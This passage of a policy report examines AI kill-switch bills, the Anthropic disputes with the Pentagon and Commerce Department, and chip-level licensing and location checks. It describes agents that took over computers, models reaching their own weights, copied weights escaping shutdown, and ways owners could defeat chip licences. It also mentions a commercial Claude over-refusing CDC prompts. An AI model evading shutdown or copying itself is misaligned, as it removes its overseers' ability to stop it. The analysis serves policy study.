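The reply is strongest when one customer's agents are at fault, because suspending that customer's account does not affect the hospital. If the fault is in the model itself, the hospital needs the backup or the earlier version listed in the bill. An earlier version is useful only if the developer can restore it quickly and the hospital has tested its software with it. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and it was not acting under a government order. CISA would therefore have to make developers keep a fallback ready, which the bill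 allows but does not require.

### Mistakes, political misuse and neglect

A Secretary could stop a model by mistake, or to punish a company that had displeased the President. H.R. 9917 offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, act proportionately and report to Congress. Lieu presents the bill as giving the government clear authority and a clear process, unlike in June, when the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

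This protection is weak, however, because the bill defines loss of control so broadly that an official looking for a pretext could probably find one, and the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit, so the public might see little of the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act protects better than H.R. 9917 against prolonged misuse of power because it requires written findings, expiry dates and published final orders. Its protection is weaker at the start, because no court may review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. H.R. 9917 would let a company go to court at once. A combined law could take the expiry dates from the FRONTIER Act and the early access to a court from H.R. 9917.

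Officials might also fail to use the power when they should. In September, President Trump called the fear of AI taking over a hoax, and a Secretary who agreed with him would be unlikely to order a shutdown based on weak early signs. The duty to maintain a kill switch is useful even then, because the company can use it without an order.

### Agents that have left the developer's servers

An order to stop inference works on agents that depend on a model hosted on the developer's servers, even if the agents themselves run on a customer's machine. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion depended on OpenAI's systems in this way, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

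Bill Gates made a similar point when he dismissed the debate over kill switches. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers by themselves and resist being shut down. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. OpenAI's agents had taken over computers in July, but the company could still stop them. Gates is right that better monitoring would have helped more than a better switch in that case. In September, however, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm quickly and the run still continued for hours, so a developer needs both monitoring and a switch.

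An order to the developer achieves much less if an agent or a thief has already copied the weights to another machine. H.R. 9917 counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident, which might prompt an order before the weights are copied elsewhere, but it provides no way to find or stop a copy afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knew of an order and helped the developer to defy it, but not a thief working alone. The bills also do little about models that developers publish for download. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, one of the groups that endorsed H.R. 9917, calls that bill a step in the right direction and accepts that more work is needed.

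Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access. Organisations could then block an unknown agent from their own systems without knowing where its model runs.

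### Prospects in Congress

None of the American bills had become law by the start of December 2026. On 26 November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, and their party won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, so a new version would have a better-placed sponsor. Before the elections, Trump threatened to veto Democratic legislation. The bill's Republican co-sponsor might make a veto less likely, but Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI.

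Kennedy's bill seemed unlikely to advance even before Paul objected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported the day before that senators did not expect any of the AI bills then under discussion to move. Trahan had not yet turned her revised outline of the FRONTIER Act into bill text when Broadband Breakfast reported on it in late November. The act's rule on state laws would affect California most, because any kill-switch requirement there still needs a change in state law.

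## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department: disputes over who can switch off a model

While Congress debated new shutdown powers, two disputes in 2026 showed what officials and a developer could already do. In the spring the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might disable its model Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the court filings do not support that claim. In June the Commerce Department used export law against two newer Anthropic models, and every customer lost access to them in less than a day.

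### The Pentagon's accusation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin thought the two threats were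 hard to reconcile because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On Friday 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo on the Monday. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during operations. Government lawyers repeated the warning in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military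 operation.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed Claude

Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, which then runs it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that from then on the company cannot access a model in classified systems, see how the Pentagon uses it, or disable or alter it by technical means. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, told the California court that a deployed model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. He added that Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy, which contains the two disputed limits, is only a contract term.

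Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his word alone is not conclusive. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems in question, and the government could have described how a stop command might reach them but never did. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates. By August, Lin could treat Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

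The worry about updates is better founded. Anthropic replaces a Claude model by training a new one, and that training affects what the new model refuses to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But a developer that wanted a military model to fail at certain tasks could try to train it that way. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, though a hidden fault could still get through.

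Lin accepted that many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic in particular. Lin attributed that distrust to the company's public criticism.

Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander has good reason to dislike such a term, but it would not have let Anthropic switch off the model. Claude would have kept running even if an officer had not called, and Anthropic, if it found out, could only have complained of a breach of contract.

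### Two laws and two results

The Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for protected speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage to an open disagreement over a contract.

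The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

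Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That fear concerns how Anthropic builds a model before delivery and does not depend on a remote switch. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but held that the law at issue did not require a bad motive.

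The difference comes partly from wording. The law in the California case concerns an adversary who may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. The other law says "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. Anthropic objects that this reading makes every government contractor a presumptive risk. This is a good objection because every software company arranges what its product will and won't do. The law also requires that a designation be necessary for national security and that milder measures not be reasonably available, but those conditions protect a supplier only if judges are willing to question the Secretary's view that they are met. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement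 of restrictions", a passage quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The September ruling does not extend to the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a prediction.

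### Who switched Claude off

Only the government cut off access to Claude in this dispute. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order. The Department of Homeland Security used firewalls to block its staff from Anthropic's tools, and the Treasury had removed the models within a week. None of these agencies needed Anthropic's cooperation. The government had the legal authority and the technical means to stop using Claude, while Anthropic had a contractual right to limit two uses and influence over the next model.

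The Pentagon cancelled an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and the company told the court that it feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked whether they could safely keep dealing with it. The dispute also hurt contractors that had no part in it. Their trade associations told the court of terminated contracts and of products that members would have to re-engineer, and one Anthropic partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. The agencies lost a tool that Hegseth himself had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

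### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use its Mythos and Fable models anywhere in the world. This applied even to a French engineer in San Francisco, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

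The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company concluded it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It announced the suspension on the day of the letter, leaving customers at most a few hours to prepare.

If the wholesaler's purchasing agent had been running on Fable 5, the timer would have started the harness as usual that night and the credentials and supplier's portal would have worked, but every request to the model would have failed. Staff could have connected the harness to another model, since the letter covered only the Mythos and Fable families, but they would have had to test the agent again. The company might have been without the agent for most of June, or for only an evening if it had already tested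 a fallback.

Access returned in steps, and Mayer Brown reports that the department authorised release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said in a public notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day. Press reports describe an 18-day suspension of Fable 5. The legal restriction lasted 18 days, but ordinary customers were without both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 19.

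The department had acted on concerns about the models' security capabilities. If those concerns were well founded, stopping the models worldwide within a day was an effective response. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In this case, the government had the legal authority to cut off foreigners' access but depended on Anthropic to do it, and Anthropic could not lawfully leave them connected. The suspension affected customers most directly, including Americans whom the letter did not concern. Even now that it has ended, developers and their customers must consider whether they need controls that check their users' nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises.

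| | Pentagon dispute | June suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the model | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic, as a service to customers |
| Legal authority | The Pentagon over what it buys; Anthropic over the terms of the contract | The Commerce Department, under export law |
| Technical power to stop it | The government, as the user | Anthropic |
| Who bore the cost | Anthropic, contractors and agencies | Customers worldwide, and Anthropic |

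The Pentagon had its own copy of the model, which Anthropic could not access. In June, an official had to write to only one company because everyone else depended on that company.

### Arguments for a central switch

The June suspension is good evidence that central control is faster, which is the main argument for it. If 50 organisations each ran their own copy of a model instead, a developer that found a dangerous fault in it would have to contact all 50. Even if most of them acted within an hour, the fault would remain in use for a week if one took that long. Anthropic would be in this position if it found such a fault in a Claude Gov model, since it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement.

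The developer also knows its model best. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in a January e-mail to Michael, basing the company's proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. But only the customer knows what a stop would interrupt. These are reasons to let the developer diagnose the fault and the customer choose when to stop the model, at least where a delay of a few minutes is safe.

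A developer that runs the model itself can repair it once for everybody, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but repairing the Pentagon's copies requires making a new model, testing it and installing it.

### Arguments against it

A central switch is a single point of failure, as CrowdStrike's update system was in 2024. Releasing patches in stages reduces that risk, but doing the same with an emergency stop would delay it and largely defeat its purpose. The switch is also a target for theft, and although threshold signatures make it harder for a thief to use, they don't stop an official who obtains a valid order from the keyholders.

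Whoever controls the switch can use it to coerce customers, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. A supplier that could cut off a customer in the middle of an operation would have great influence over the next contract, even if it never did so. The usual reply is that customers can buy from several suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many others to choose from. That protects a customer from any one company, but not from a government that can send the same letter to all of them.

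The most serious objection is that AI could make it easier to seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought, sets out the argument. Anyone trying to seize a state has needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and their ability to refuse has been a safeguard. That safeguard weakens if AI systems can do their work. The paper describes three routes to a coup: leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities for itself.

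Remote control affects all three, to different degrees. Someone who can only stop agents can paralyse a ministry but cannot make its agents work for him. Patching might let him change whom they serve, so the power to patch calls for stricter limits than the power to stop. The power to stop agents selectively falls between the two, because an official who can switch off every agent except those of his own faction gains exclusive access without building anything.

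Defenders of central control can answer that a court or a developer could use the same switch to defeat a coup by disabling the plotters' agents. This is true as long as the plotters do not control the switch. In the Pentagon dispute, each side saw itself as the safeguard. Hegseth accused Anthropic's unelected executives of seeking a veto over military decisions. Anthropic argued that a promise to stay within the law was not enough, because existing law had not been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both can be right, because a company that can refuse some uses of its models restrains a government but also gains power that voters did not give it.

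Whoever runs the servers for a hosted model can turn it off, so a central switch is hardly avoidable. The practical choice is whether to have rules for using that power.

### Limits on the power, and the delay they add

| Limit | Abuse it prevents | Delay it adds to a stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | One person acting alone | Minutes if both are on call, hours if not | The second person may be a subordinate |
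| Customer-held keys | A supplier that disables or alters a customer's model | None if the customer agrees; otherwise no limit | A customer can block a justified stop |
| Narrow orders | Harm to people who are not the target | Little if the overseer can already identify the target | The same precision helps an official to single out opponents |
| Public logs | Secret stops and reasons invented later | None if publication follows the stop | They expose an abuse only afterwards |
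| Notice and appeal | Mistaken or vindictive orders | 30 days or more before the stop, none if the appeal follows it | A court may rule too late to matter |

Two-party approval works only if the second party is independent. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before a designation like the one Lin struck down. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this broke the Pentagon's rules. In an emergency, waiting for even an honest second approver lets the faulty agent keep running. A better rule would let one person stop an agent for an hour and require a second person's approval to extend the stop.

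With customer-held keys, the customer's systems accept a new model or a stop order only if the customer has also signed it. The Pentagon already has similar protection because it runs its own copies and decides when to replace them. The drawback of customer-held keys is that nobody outside can stop a faulty model while the customer hesitates. A contract can reduce this problem by listing the faults for which the customer must stop the model within a stated time, although such a clause is harder to enforce against an army than against a wholesaler.

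Keeping an order narrow takes suitable technology as well as careful drafting. Lutnick's letter covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to separate them from other users, so the stop applied to everyone. To obey such a letter precisely, a developer would have to know every user's nationality, which would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people. Hegseth's order was too broad as written. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. They also told the court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then many customers had begun looking for alternatives.

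A public log should record who ordered a stop, when, against what, and why. The time matters as much as the reason because it can show whether the reason was written after the decision. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and the formal determination came on the Tuesday. Lin inferred, partly from this sequence, that officials had produced the reasons to fit a decision already made. An agency can temporarily withhold sensitive details and still publish the date and a short statement of the grounds, so a log need not slow an urgent stop.

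Notice before a stop gives the target a chance to correct a mistake. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied normally gives a company 30 days to answer. The Secretary can postpone this step if national security urgently requires it, and Hegseth did so while letting the military keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic argued that these two decisions contradict each other. The appeals court excused the missing steps as harmless because, the court reasoned, they would not have changed his mind. If that reasoning stands, an official who is determined enough can avoid the duty to listen. Lin rejected a similar argument in California because nobody can be sure what Hegseth would have decided after a fuller process.

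Appeals after the event add no delay, but they may be decided too late. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule. If Anthropic had sued on the day of Lutnick's letter and the judge had ruled as quickly as Lin, the decision would have come on 29 June, one day before the department gave way. An appeal to the official who issued the order, as H.R. 9917 would provide, is faster, but that official would have to admit a mistake.

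When a stop lasts days, an expiry date protects customers better than a right to sue. If Lutnick's letter had lapsed after 72 hours unless an independent panel renewed it, Commerce could still have stopped the models on 12 June, but it would have had to defend the decision by 15 June.

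## Licensed chips, and models with no command channel

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because customers could use them only as a hosted service. If it had published the weights for download, it could have stopped offering the files but could not have disabled the copies people already had.

Model weights are data, so anyone who has a copy can run the model without contacting the developer or using a machine that the developer can switch off. The developer could supply software that refuses to start the model without current permission, but the weights also work with software that has no such check.

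An agent running on someone else's computer is just as hard to command. Suppose a former employee of the wholesaler copies the purchasing agent and a downloaded model to a machine he rents, then uses the agent to send false orders to the suppliers. Neither the wholesaler nor the model's developer has a command channel to this copy, so they have to ask others for help. The suppliers can revoke the key it uses and block traffic from its address, and the company renting him the machine can suspend his account.

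Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and that cloud companies can't reach machines on the customer's own premises. If the former employee moves the agent to a computer at home, suppliers can still refuse its orders, but they will have to block each new address it uses. An agent that needs no outside service, such as one sorting through stolen customer records, could keep working with every connection cut. Large systems are also hard to shut down because they run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

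### Putting the permission into the chip

The chips that run the largest models are much harder to copy than the models' weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few companies dominate the chips' design and manufacture, and that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. A rule for those chips could leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

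*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes adding a security module to every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar small processor that would hold a signed certificate and receive new rules through firmware updates. Both works present this as a way to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

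A chip's operating licence has to expire because a stop order might never arrive. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The licence usually authorises a set amount of computing work instead of a set number of hours.

### An operating licence, step by step

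The most detailed early design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. It works as follows:

1. Each chip has a device number that is very hard to change. The owner sends this number to the regulator, by e-mail if the chip has no network connection.
2. The regulator signs a licence that contains the device number, a licence number and an amount of use, measured in clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work).
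3. When the chip starts, it checks the signature, confirms that the device number is its own, and rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used.
4. The chip records the licence number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

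Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last about 7.7 days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A regulator who decides to stop the chip just after it has started a new licence must wait more than a week. If the owner has saved four more licences, the wait rises to about 39 days.

Preventing such stockpiles would inconvenience honest owners. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off, so an owner with no spare could not restart it until the regulator issued another. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof from the chip that it has used its earlier licences before they issue more. Regulators would still have to decide how many spares to allow.

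Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND that slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely, so a one-day job would take 100 days. This would make training a large model impractical but still let the owner save data and shut down in an orderly way. However, a small model might remain usable at that speed, so a regulator could not assume that slowing the chip had stopped a dangerous agent.

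### What exists and what needs hardening

Much of this technology is already in commercial use. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications. According to Petrie and Ansari, NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has several of the necessary parts.

| Part of the licence system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Secret keys built into the H100 during manufacture | Proof that an owner with laboratory equipment cannot extract them |
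| Signature checks | The H100 rejects firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, and old versions | Firmware that also checks licences |
| Record of used licences | Protected memory that stores the oldest permitted firmware version | Certainty that it has enough free space |
| Meter | Counters for operations, memory traffic and power | Protection from tampering, since engineers built the counters for debugging |
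| Loss of function | Intel On Demand, which unlocks paid features on some Intel chips | A block that an owner cannot bypass |

Limited free space in protected memory could become a practical problem. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits may be available. If each licence lasts 7.7 days and permanently uses one bit, 100 bits would last about two years. Longer licences would make the memory last longer, but would also delay stopping a chip.

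Physical protection is the largest gap. Chip security has mostly protected owners from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that under a licence system the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. As an intermediate step, it suggests chips that show permanent signs of tampering, which would be adequate wherever inspectors can visit.

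*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes delivering licences on physical media where necessary, so that even a data centre with no outside connection could comply. A courier might then have to carry licences for thousands of chips every week, and a late delivery would idle them all.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make tampering too laborious to be worthwhile. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat the work on every chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

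Every block produces a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so nobody can replay an old licence. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licences per block per day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the signing service failed, every chip would eventually stop.

Petrie proposes licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection. But each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. If a storm cut both the electricity and the network, the chips could not resume work when the electricity returned, even if operators had just renewed their licences. The data centre would need the satellite link or hand-carried storage that Petrie suggests for emergencies.

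*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a single processor instead of thousands of blocks. The processor would monitor what the AI chip does, and later updates could change what the processor can verify. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how to build the processor and its secure enclosure. According to Ansari, one enclosure is easier to protect than circuits spread across a chip, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

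These designs are untested. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months to build. Two years later, Ansari still listed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches among the mechanisms without working prototypes. The 0.5% figure is therefore a calculation from transistor counts, and attackers have had no working device to test.

Ansari repeats the estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years for the chips to become widespread enough. If companies began in January 2027, licensed chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A firmware version could arrive much sooner, but it would give the least protection against an owner willing to open the chip.

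### Why a chip cannot pick out one agent

Even a perfect licence system would be a poor way to stop the wholesaler's purchasing agent. A hosted model runs on many chips, and each chip handles requests from many customers. One chip might produce the order for twelve times too many saucepans just before it checks a hospital prescription, and the agent's next request might go to a different chip. If the regulator let the first chip's licence lapse, the hospital would lose capacity and the agent would keep running on other chips.

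Meters do not help, because they measure how much work a chip does, not what the work means. O'Gara and colleagues list what a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy and clock cycles. Some combinations of these counts may distinguish training a model from running one. But they would not reveal that an agent had ordered 48 saucepans when the wholesaler wanted four, because a correct order for 48 would take the same computation.

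*Resourced Authority* (2026) applies chip licences to deployed agents and has the same limit. In its design, a licence names a model, a computing budget and a period, and the hardware enforces the budget without outside contact. The hardware cannot assess whether the agent has done harm, so people or software outside the chip must do so before the next licence is due. A budget for one model is more precise than a budget for a whole chip, but it still covers every agent that uses the model. It also requires a trustworthy way to establish which model the chip is running.

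A gateway or a credential is therefore a better way to stop a single agent. A chip licence suits larger targets, such as a stolen shipment of chips or a data centre whose operator refuses to stop a dangerous model. If regulators applied licensing mainly to data-centre chips, as CNAS recommends, it would miss small agents, because a small downloaded model can run on an ordinary computer.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

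NVIDIA published its objections in August 2025, in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. China's regulator had just summoned the company over suspected back doors (hidden ways into a system) in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA therefore had a commercial reason to reject kill switches firmly, though that does not make its arguments wrong.

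NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would give attackers a single point from which to disable machines everywhere. The company's chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic systems as well as in AI data centres. NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust. NVIDIA distinguishes a hardware switch from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses and controls, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

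CNAS had answered some of NVIDIA's points before NVIDIA made them. Its January 2024 report argues that licences need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because the owner would know about the licence and take part in renewing it. In December, CNAS (2024) added that hardware controls can be well or badly designed, and cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example because it allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, which protects the customer and deters theft.

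This answers the charge of secrecy well but does not rebut the comparison with the parking brake. The Secure Enclave mainly serves the phone's owner, while an operating licence is meant to let someone else stop the owner's chip. Limiting licences to data-centre chips would exempt most scanners and radar systems, but not a hospital that rents computing from a data centre.

The danger of a single point of failure also remains. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that attackers or a misaligned AI system could misuse remote disabling, causing financial losses and in some cases endangering people. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends requiring several independent parties to sign licences and giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft exposes only some of the chips. Chips would become permanently useless if someone destroyed every copy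 of their key, so the paper also recommends keeping backups in several places, although each backup is another place from which the key could be stolen.

Defenders of licences can add that NVIDIA already has a key of comparable power. Petrie's 2024 paper notes that anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware pass as genuine. But someone would still have to install that firmware on each machine, whereas licensed chips would stop by themselves once the renewals ended, so an attack on the licensing service could affect more machines with less effort.

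Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical ones, since many governments would refuse to depend on chips that another government could disable. The general case against a central switch is also stronger here, because the switch would affect every model on the chip. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to consent before the switch is used, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such a system in detail.

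### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check shows where a chip is without disabling it. A server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, for example, a chip that replies within that time cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the position.

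A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip that replies slowly as possibly being in a forbidden place, although ordinary network congestion would then cause false alarms. A more serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and let another chip answer from the permitted location. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run the checks for less than $1 million over several years. That makes location checks far cheaper than operating licences and closer to practical use.

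"Region locking" combines location checks with disabling, so a chip stops if it cannot prove that it is in a permitted place. The version of the U.S. Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to none in March 2026 did not require companies to add location tracking or remote disabling, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. The bill's supporters nevertheless describe it as mandating location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would require manufacturers to report credible signs of smuggling.

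The difference comes from the definition of a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require one of these for exported advanced chips. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who expects an inspector can hide the evidence. This is a sound objection to relying on audits alone.

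The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. In November, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

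NVIDIA's own products support his account. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software for large groups of its chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers could decline to install it. By May 2026 the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, could confirm cryptographically that a chip was genuine and its configuration unaltered, but only for NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. At the end of November the company announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the software. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it can show government auditors where the chips are.

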